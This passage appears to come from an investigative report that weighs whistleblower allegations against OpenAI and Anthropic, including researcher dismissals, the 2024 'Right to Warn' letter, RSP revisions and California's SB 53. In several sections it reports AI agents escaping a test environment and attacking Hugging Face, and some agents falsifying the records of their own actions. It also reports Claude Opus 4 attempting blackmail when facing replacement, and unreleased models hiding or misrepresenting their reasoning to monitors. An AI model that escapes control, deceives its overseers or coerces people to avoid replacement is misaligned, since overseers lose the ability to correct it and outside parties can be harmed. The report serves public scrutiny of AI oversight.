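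Izmailov's dismissal could help show whether OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak or over his security memo to the board, but the details of Izmailov's case are not public. Izmailov had also spent time on the safety team, and OpenAI reportedly fired him at the same time for the same kind of offence. If he had shared something similar and had never complained about security, that would suggest OpenAI fired people for leaks whether or not they had sent the board a memo. If his leak was much more serious, the comparison would support Aschenbrenner's account.

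Several documents could corroborate Aschenbrenner's account. Formal warnings are normally written, and the one OpenAI gave him should state the reason for it. If it named the memo, it would prove that OpenAI had already punished him once for going to the board. It would not prove that the company fired him for the same reason months later, but it would make that much more likely. The directors who received the memo could also say whether they pressed management about it and how management reacted.

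None of this seems to be public. Aschenbrenner says the company told him the memo contributed to his dismissal, but Bourgeois specifically denied that his concerns did. The allegation that OpenAI fired him in part for warning the board is **contested**.

### Reasons given aloud

Disputes like this one are common, and documents seldom resolve them. Employers in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, so a manager may explain a dismissal in a short conversation and write nothing down. The two people may then remember it differently. Lawyers often advise managers to say as little as possible, because a former employee can challenge any stated reason.

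A company that refuses to discuss a dismissal may also be protecting the employee. It would be unfair for OpenAI to publish accusations against a named person who had no chance to answer them, and an investigation may involve other people's private messages. Its silence is therefore weak evidence that it has something to hide, but it is stronger evidence if the former employee asks for the details and the company still refuses.

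California law entitles former employees to copies of personnel records about their performance or about any grievance concerning them. Those records would normally include a warning or a written complaint, but probably not messages between executives. A company may also withhold a report that its lawyers wrote.

Motives can also be mixed. A company might fire an employee for a small leak that it would have overlooked if he had not also annoyed its managers with complaints. The managers could truthfully say that he broke a rule, even though he would have kept his job without the complaints. Aschenbrenner describes a case of this kind. Proof that he broke OpenAI's rules on confidential information would not refute his account, because he could still be right about why the penalty was so severe.

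When a dismissal may have had mixed motives, California's main whistleblower law first requires the employee to show that a protected complaint contributed to it. The employer must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for a legitimate reason. But the law generally protects people who report suspected law-breaking, and a memo about weak defences against spies probably would not have qualified.

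### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI faced a similar dispute two years later. On 1 October 2026, it said it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reported. The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety.

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety bodies and gave their own accounts on X. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) together give the fullest versions.

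| Person | Work at OpenAI | Reason the company gave, by that person's account | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, which was reviewing the Hugging Face attack | The way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | Keeping advanced models open to monitoring, and investigating the attack | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
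| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | She opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she opened the message by mistake |

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He wrote that he heard no details of what he had said to METR or when, and that "nothing was put in writing". If so, he has no document to show a journalist or a lawyer. But a company that carries out what it calls a thorough investigation almost certainly has notes, copies of messages and a record of who approved the outcome, even if OpenAI gave him none of these.

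According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three wrote in Balesni's defence that he had checked with his managers throughout and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. They also wrote that board members and executives had supported his work. His managers could confirm or deny this account, and it could be checked against their emails.

Wang's account is the easiest to check. She said that she had asked the IT department to remove her access to the executive's inbox, that it had not done so, and that she told the executive about her mistake "within minutes". Each step should have left a timestamped record. If those records match her account, OpenAI's stated reason for firing her would look weak, unless it had found something else. Records showing that she opened the inbox repeatedly would discredit her explanation.

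The three also denied leaking to The Information, which had reported in September that OpenAI's newest models might be harder to monitor. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". All three had posted about AI safety in the weeks before they were fired. Wang had coined the word "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown in AI development, and in July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling for one. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but holding views that so many people in the industry shared only weakly explains why OpenAI fired these three.

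### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied on 9 October. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes its statement that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company called their conduct a significant breach of trust. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

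The phrase "went beyond" suggests that their work with the evaluator was at least part of the problem. This supports Korbak's account of what OpenAI told him, even though the company told Forlini nothing that linked the dismissals to METR. The phrase also fits Wang's case, which concerned an inbox and did not involve outsiders.

OpenAI has not said which rules the three broke. TechCrunch asked about this and about how the company protects employees who raise concerns, but got no direct answer, according to Bot Mutiny. In their letter, the three wrote that the policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". That is hard to reconcile with a breach of "clear policies", at least for Korbak and Balesni. A dated copy of the rules would show whether they were clear when the two men acted. METR, which knows what Korbak told it, declined to comment.

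OpenAI also gave journalists an internal memo by a research leader, whom it did not name. The author praised the three for their work, agreed with the recommendations in their letter, and wrote that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns". OpenAI said it had sent the memo to staff on 7 October, the day before the three went public.

The memo is still weak evidence of why OpenAI fired them, even though it was not a response to their posts. The Wall Street Journal had reported the dismissals six days earlier, so the dispute was already public when the author wrote the memo, and OpenAI chose to release only this document. The author describes no misconduct. A message exchanged by the decision-makers before the dismissals would be much stronger evidence.

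The claim that OpenAI fired the three for their safety work or opinions is **contested** for the same reason as Aschenbrenner's claim. The three describe what OpenAI told them, and OpenAI denies that it fired them for those reasons.

### What 2026 adds to 2024

In both cases, OpenAI accused safety researchers of sharing information improperly, and researchers replied that talking to outside experts was a normal part of their work. Wang linked the cases herself, writing that the three were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances".

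The later dismissals make Aschenbrenner's account only slightly more believable, because retaliation is not the only possible explanation for the resemblance. Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most of their colleagues do, because evaluators and academics work on the same problems. A company that enforced strict confidentiality rules without regard to people's opinions would still catch many safety researchers breaking them.

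OpenAI's disputed dismissals are evidence of how little the public can learn about such decisions. In one that had nothing to do with leaks, the company fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plans for AI erotica, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by KFGO, a radio station. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Outsiders again had no documents against which to check either account.

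No court filing has changed this so far, and neither Aschenbrenner nor any of the other three appears to have sued OpenAI. The main later document is a letter from 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives, who asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on the company's models until there was independent oversight. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter. Such a letter can put pressure on a company, but this one adds no new evidence about why OpenAI fired anyone.

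### The records that would decide it

Most of the necessary records probably exist. A judge, or an independent investigator whom both sides trusted, could read them without publishing anyone's private messages:

- Aschenbrenner's memo, the messages with which he sent it to the directors, and the formal warning that followed
- the document he shared, in both its internal and external versions
- the rules on sharing information that applied on each date, and any permission from a manager
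- access logs for the executive's inbox, with Wang's request to the IT department and her message to the executive
- Korbak's and Balesni's messages to METR and other outside groups
- messages among the people who decided on each dismissal, from before they told the employee
- OpenAI's disciplinary records for everyone who committed a similar breach

Dates matter in nearly all of these disputes. If OpenAI began investigating an employee the day after they complained, it would look like retaliation. If it began a month before the complaint, the complaint could not have caused the investigation, though it might still have made the penalty harsher.

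The disciplinary records would probably be the most useful, because they bear on motive without depending on anyone's honesty about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 employees shared similar material with outsiders, that three of them had complained about safety, and that the company fired exactly those three. There are 220 ways to choose three people from 12:

$$\frac{12 \times 11 \times 10}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 220$$

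If complaints had played no part and the 12 employees' breaches were equally serious, the company would have had a 1 in 220 chance of picking the three who had complained. Firing only those three would therefore be strong evidence of retaliation, even if nobody had mentioned a complaint in writing. If the company had fired all 12, the three would have no grounds to say it had singled them out.

Deciding which breaches are similar is the difficult part. Sending an evaluator a test result is less serious than sending a competitor the plans for a new model, but a company could describe almost any breach as uniquely serious. The investigator would have to compare the material itself, preferably before learning which employees had complained.

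## The claim that AI companies withhold what they know about risk

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies "possess substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how great the risks of different harms are. They added that the companies had only weak duties to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

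This is the broadest of the seven allegations. It concerns a whole industry, and the signers named no event or document that outsiders could look up.

### The signers and their requests

Eleven of the letter's thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Jacob Hilton were among the five former OpenAI employees who gave their names. Six signers stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter is therefore good evidence of what people inside OpenAI thought, but much weaker evidence about other companies.

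The signers asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- no agreements that ban criticism of the company over risks, and no threats to vested equity because of such criticism
- an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- freedom for staff to raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

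OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and that it already had an anonymous hotline for staff. It did not deny having unpublished information about risks.

Anthropic later adopted rules that partly match the requests. In its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement terms to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously. But those reports go to people inside the company, not to a regulator, and the promise of protection from retaliation covers only people who make these reports, not employees who publish confidential information.

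### Three claims that need different evidence

People who cite the letter usually believe that AI companies have information about risk that outsiders lack, that the companies do not share it, and that they privately consider the risks graver than they say in public. The signers never made the last claim, and they pointed out that the companies had openly acknowledged serious risks.

Developers test their models before anyone else can use them, so it is easy to show that information about risk exists. Showing that a company is not sharing a result requires only the dates of the test and of publication. It is far harder to show that a company considers a risk more serious in private than it says in public, because that requires two assessments of the same risk from about the same time, one written for colleagues and one for the public, and the company controls the private one.

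When the letter appeared, the public had been using GPT-4o for 22 days. OpenAI had already tested the model for catastrophic risk but did not publish the results for another 65 days. It is therefore **confirmed** that in June 2024 OpenAI had unpublished information about risk and was not sharing it.

The scores the company eventually published were fairly reassuring, so its earlier silence did not mean that those scores were alarming.

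### Missing system cards and unwelcome findings

Developers have continued to publish some safety results late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's version of a system card, about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That policy is reasonable if the model has no dangerous capabilities beyond those of an already documented model, but outsiders would need test results to check this.

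These cases support the complaint that companies share too little, but they provide little evidence of hidden danger. A company might delay a card because the results are bad, or because staff have not finished writing it by the launch date.

Companies have also published results that make them look bad. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 per cent of runs of a fictional test scenario in which it faced replacement. It also released the model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card included GPT-4o's poor score in long conversations about self-harm, and the Raine family's lawyers are now using that score against the company. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity.

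A company trying to look safer than it believed it was would probably have left these findings out, so they are evidence against systematic concealment. The evidence is weaker because publishing frightening results can also help a company, since they suggest that its model is powerful and earn it a reputation for candour. A company could also publish a vivid result from an artificial test and withhold a duller one that worries its staff more.

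Comparisons between companies have the same limitation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes grades for information sharing, and its researchers asked companies about whistleblowing, outside testing and the models they use internally. Graders can compare what companies disclose, but they cannot lower a company's grade for a finding they don't know about. The index ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind highest overall. The 2024 signers had worked at these three companies, so other companies may well share less.

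### What outsiders could see after the Hugging Face attack

The most detailed record of how much a company lets outsiders see concerns an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the attack a "warning shot" and disclosed that some of the misbehaviour had become more common as the company trained a model. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI was not required to publish so much detail.

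Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's technical report omitted the exact prompt the company had given the agents and contained no code, whereas Hugging Face had published specific lines of code and evidence from its own systems.

The timing of the discovery makes it less clear that OpenAI withheld what it knew. One team at the company noticed early signs of the misbehaviour in late May. OpenAI says the people who led its response to a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those signs were. The company connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, about a week after the worst of it, and said so publicly the next day.

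If this account is right, OpenAI possessed important information about risk for nearly two months without hiding it, because nobody in charge had understood it. The 2024 signers' wording covers this case, but an accusation of concealment would need evidence that someone understood the information and decided to withhold it.

#### The terms of the outside review

OpenAI also let in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

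| Subject | What the reviewers had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and which they used to analyse the data | The main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also locked away from its own researchers |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files | Direct access to data on OpenAI's systems |
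| Period | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data from 7 July onwards | The first signs in May, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |
| Questions | Seven agreed questions, mainly about what the agents did and why | Whether the safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI had investigated |
| Publication | Freedom to describe the general terms of their access | The final say over any other non-public information, which OpenAI could remove |

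OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and first provided a selection of about 285 transcripts. When the reviewers objected to gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller set. The reviewers tested this set by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and trying to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. This kind of check is a better safeguard against selective disclosure than a company's assurance that it has handed everything over.

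Their statement about redactions is even more useful. They wrote that, apart from omissions they marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had seen the private material and knew what the public would see, so they could judge whether the hidden part was worse, and on the seven questions it apparently was not. They could not judge this for anything outside those questions, including the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

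The reviewers' independence is debatable. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting reviewers, and said this worry had affected "judgment calls" in the drafting and redaction. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could cut what it didn't like and refuse access in future.

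The reader is right about OpenAI's power, but the reviewers disclosed these terms themselves, and their findings were unflattering. They reported that hundreds of agents had joined the attack and that some had experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions.

METR thinks outside experts in future investigations should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The reviewers at OpenAI could not run the main model, and their review did not cover how its behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI was more open than it had to be, but it still decided how open to be, and the 2024 signers had objected to that arrangement.

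### Staff fears about unreleased models

The strongest recent support for the idea that companies privately hold a graver view of the risks comes from Axios. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (24 November 2026), Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that the models had been difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them.

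Some of the sources thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared that the companies would put profits first.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither reply contradicts what the employees said, and Anthropic comes close to agreeing with them.

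The sources were anonymous, which is understandable because OpenAI had fired three safety researchers only weeks earlier for allegedly mishandling information. But Mills did not publish any internal assessment, and some of the people she spoke to about the debates were outside the companies. Accounts from two dozen people can show that the worry exists, but not how common it is among thousands of employees or whether the executives share it.

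#### What the companies had already said in public

By then, public statements also described serious risks. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies had published *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned of a real risk that AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing progress. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wanted the means to slow down if necessary, because each company and country was under pressure not to do so alone, but they did not call for a pause.

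The statement had 1,273 verified signers two days later, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* also lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. The blogger thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

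None of the people who signed *A Right to Warn* in 2024 while working at OpenAI gave their names. Using *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the public list for the 2026 statement, akrolsmir (2026) counted 867 named signers out of 1,134 on the first day. The 2024 signers accused their employers of withholding information, whereas the 2026 signers supported a request that their employers had approved, so the difference doesn't mean that criticising an AI company had become safe.

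The statement makes a large gap between public and private views less likely in 2026. Chief executives now warn openly that AI may outrun human control, so their private views would have to be very bleak to be worse. But the employees who spoke to Mills were describing particular models, and a company can issue a general warning about the future without telling the public that a model it already runs internally has resisted attempts to contain it.

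The February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework offers a partial way to check this claim. If the company determines that a model it uses internally poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, it must publish a discussion of that model within 30 days. Someone with access to the messages the model's testers sent each other could compare them with the published discussion. Until someone does, nobody can verify the claim that companies privately see more serious risks in their unreleased models than they acknowledge publicly.

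### Anthropic's promise to pause

The 2024 signers also wrote that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not be enough to change this.

Anthropic had seemed the best counterexample. In 2023 it promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*.

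Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. It says that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic now promises to delay its work only in narrower circumstances. One is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors. Another is when all its close competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe and Anthropic has yet to match them.

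Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it sounded. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, describes a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. The original policy limited this exception to an "extreme emergency", but Anthropic broadened it in the second version. Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI director who led Anthropic's 2026 revision of the policy, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding commitment. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

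Critics disagreed about how much the change mattered. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but thought it more honest to withdraw them openly than to break them quietly later. Williams and Freund were negative about the new policy at first but became more positive after studying it closely, particularly because it requires Anthropic to publish safety goals and regular risk reports. They were less worried than others about the loss of the promise, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

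The episode supports the signers' distrust of voluntary promises. Anthropic, which had a reputation for caution, withdrew its central safety commitment because of competition, and its internal governance did not stop it. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, the board approved the new policy unanimously.

It is weaker support for the complaint about withholding information, because the promise concerned pausing, not disclosure. Anthropic now promises more disclosure than before. It has committed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover some internal models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. A large number of employees can read the unredacted version and object if the public one is misleading. Outside reviewers must see the unredacted version only when the model is exceptionally capable and the company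 has redacted so much that readers could not judge the report's conclusions. Otherwise Anthropic is "grading its own homework", as Williams and Freund put it.

Another of Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy bears more directly on whether public assessments can be trusted. Under the old policy, the company might have had to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work if it declared that a model had reached a higher level of danger. This gave it an incentive not to make that declaration, which Williams and Freund say could have given a misleading picture of the risk. No public evidence shows that anyone at Anthropic understated a result for this reason, but such an incentive could plausibly make a company's published view milder than its private one without anyone telling an outright lie. OpenAI's rule against releasing models above a set level of risk creates a similar incentive.

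### Using later events to judge a 2024 claim

The events of 2026 do little to show that the signers were right about what AI companies knew. Their claim concerned what companies knew on 4 June 2024. OpenAI began the training runs that produced the main model in the Hugging Face attack only in the spring of 2026, so nobody could have been hiding that model's test results in 2024. The attack does show that the signers were right to worry about AI systems that people cannot control, but a person can make a good forecast without having seen any secret evidence.

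Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious incident by 2026 was 60 per cent likely if companies were privately more alarmed in 2024 than they admitted, and 50 per cent likely if they were not. A reader who had thought hidden alarm 50 per cent likely would, after the incident, think it about 55 per cent likely. Most of what made the attack possible happened after 2024, so the attack is weak evidence of what executives thought then.

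A document written at the time but disclosed later would be much better evidence. One example would be a risk assessment from spring 2024 in which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reached a harsher conclusion than the company published. The reported analysis of GPT-4o's persuasiveness might qualify, but it is not public and was reportedly written after the launch. No exhibit from Musk's lawsuit seems to compare OpenAI's internal conclusions about risk with its published ones.

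The signers also doubted that AI companies could "all be relied upon" to share information about risk voluntarily, a prediction best tested against later events. Because they wrote "all", one clear failure is enough to support them, and OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a system card is a reasonable candidate. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack is a good example of voluntary disclosure, but it does not refute a prediction that some companies would sometimes fail to disclose. California, New York and the European Union have since made some disclosures compulsory.

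The claim that companies in 2024 privately thought the risks were graver than they said in public remains **unverifiable**. This claim is essential to the allegation as most people understand it, because every company withholds some information about its products, and doing so is not in itself a scandal. The allegation as a whole is therefore **partly confirmed**.

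## What each kind of record could and could not settle

OpenAI's exit agreements were easy to check because former employees had kept copies. Nobody outside the company can check why it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, because the warning he received and the managers' messages about him are private. The verdicts on the 2024 allegations therefore depend partly on whether a document existed and whether someone who had it wanted to publish it.

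| Record | Who makes it | When | Penalty for falsehood | What it can show | Clearest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court discovery and testimony | Staff write the documents; witnesses answer lawyers' questions | Documents at the time, testimony years later | Prosecution for lying under oath; usually none for an email | What people wrote, and what they will swear to | Two former directors on learning of ChatGPT only after its launch |
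| Leaked internal messages and papers | Employees and managers, for one another | At the time | Usually none in law | What a company told its own people | The exit agreements |
| System cards | The developer | Around a model's launch, sometimes months later | No AI-specific penalty in 2024; fines in California since 2026 | Which tests a company reports, and the scores | GPT-4o's scores, published without the dates of the main tests |
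| Framework revisions | The developer | Often after the disputed events | The same as for system cards | Which rules applied on a given date | Anthropic dropping its promise to pause |
| Regulators' findings | Officials, after an investigation | Often years later | Prosecution for people who lie to investigators | Whether a company broke a particular law | None on the 2024 allegations |
| Statements by serving staff | Employees and spokespeople | During or after the dispute | Dismissal for critics; rarely a legal penalty | Concerns inside a company, and admissions | An OpenAI safety tester confirming the single week of GPT-4o tests |

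Admissions by companies settled at least five disputed points, more than sworn testimony did. They include Microsoft's correction about GPT-4 in India and Bret Taylor's acknowledgement that WilmerHale wrote no report on Altman's dismissal. Companies generally made these admissions after journalists had published a story or asked questions, so a leak can provide evidence beyond the leaked text by prompting an admission.

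System cards and revised frameworks settled the least. They are good evidence of test scores and company rules, but the former employees mostly complained about schedules, broken promises and private conversations, which companies rarely describe in these documents.

### The restructuring agreements of October 2025

A regulator can demand documents that a journalist never sees, so an official finding on one of the allegations would be valuable evidence. The attorneys general of Delaware and California spent about a year examining OpenAI's plan to restructure, and both let it go ahead in October 2025. Neither published a finding on the former employees' allegations.

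OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and the state's attorney general represents its intended beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes how Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. She wanted the safety mission to come before shareholders' income, and she wanted the nonprofit to keep control and receive fair terms. Her review concerned a transaction, so she did not need to decide whether OpenAI had rushed a test or misled a director.

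The limits are unusually clear in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and OpenAI. Bonta agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts, and he wrote that he was "expressly and solely relying" on what the company had told him. The agreement also does not determine anyone's rights in other litigation.

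The agreement does contain a few statements about how OpenAI already worked, including that the safety and security committee's power to approve the business's actions on safety was "consistent with current practice". That is OpenAI's description of itself, so it doesn't officially confirm that the committee had been doing its job.

Musk's side also drew too much from the agreements. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) quotes his lawyer Marc Toberoff saying that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" through a deal. He was right that the deal cleared nobody, but it did not establish any unlawful conduct either. Six months earlier, OpenAI had told the court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) that Bonta had refused to make Musk a relator, a private person who sues on the state's behalf. An attorney general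 can refuse because he distrusts the applicant or prefers to handle the matter himself, so the refusal is weak evidence of whether Musk's accusations were true.

The agreements should be more useful for checking future allegations. OpenAI must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The company also had to give him the contract that sets out the committee's approval rights. The committee can halt a release even when the model passes OpenAI's risk thresholds. If someone claims in 2027 that a release bypassed the committee, investigators can compare the events with a written rule. The rules of the earlier deployment safety board are still not public.

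### Investigations without findings

No regulator or legislature appears to have made a factual finding on any of the seven allegations. The SEC has not published an outcome for the complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements. A Senate subcommittee heard testimony from Helen Toner and William Saunders in September 2024, but a hearing record shows only what witnesses said, not whether they were right.

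Newer investigations mostly concern other events. Condon's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI for information about the safety of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively". Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026) reported that 42 attorneys general had joined the investigation. On 29 September, California Attorney General Bonta served his own subpoena in an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

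Bonta sued OpenAI that November, about a year after agreeing not to oppose its restructuring. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accused the company of misleading the public about how unsafe its products were. This accusation resembles the 2024 complaint that AI companies withhold what they know about risk, but it is still an accusation, and it centres on an attack that happened two years after the complaint.

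Any of these cases could end without a finding, which is an official's statement of what happened and on what evidence, normally made after the company has had a chance to answer. Companies often settle without admitting wrongdoing, and agencies close files because they lack staff or legal authority, or have missed a deadline. A closed file is therefore poor evidence that officials disbelieved the person who complained.

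### What companies must now report

Since January 2026, a Californian law known as SB 53 has made some of the disclosures that AI companies used to choose for themselves compulsory. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report written with twelve co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the idea: companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the state gains powers to check. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. Its main demands on large developers are:

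- to publish a safety framework and follow it
- to publish any important change to the framework within 30 days, with the reasons
- to publish summaries of a new model's tests for catastrophic risk no later than its release
- to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally
- to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger
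- not to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following the framework, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith

Breaking these rules can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O’Melveny.

If the law had applied in May 2024, OpenAI might have had to publish a summary of GPT-4o's risk tests on launch day instead of in August. The law covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, so this depends on how much computation was used to train GPT-4o. The law sets no minimum time for testing and does not require companies to give test dates, so OpenAI could have published its summary on time without mentioning that the tests had taken place in one week.

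In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3 Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputes this. Two years earlier the same complaint would mainly have embarrassed the company, but under the law the attorney general could now take OpenAI to court.

Incident reporting has worked less well so far. At a state hearing on 10 August 2026, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception occurs outside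 a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside reviewers later reported falsified records, which makes deception easier to argue, but the increase in catastrophic risk would still be hard to prove. Arnold and Llerena rightly point out that officials need a report to judge how dangerous an incident was, so it makes little sense to require proof of the danger first. New York and Illinois define a critical incident the same way, so their laws have the same gap.

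The public may never see a company's incident report, because the law exempts these reports from California's public records rules and provides only for an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". In September, California's governor asked state agencies for recommendations, due on 16 November, on wider incident reporting and compulsory independent checks, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

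The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and has no billion-dollar minimum, so it could cover events below California's threshold. The Act restricts what officials can publish, but they can share confidential information with governments outside the EU under special agreements. Arnold and Llerena hope these agreements will help American officials learn about incidents that state laws miss.

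### Protection for staff who come forward

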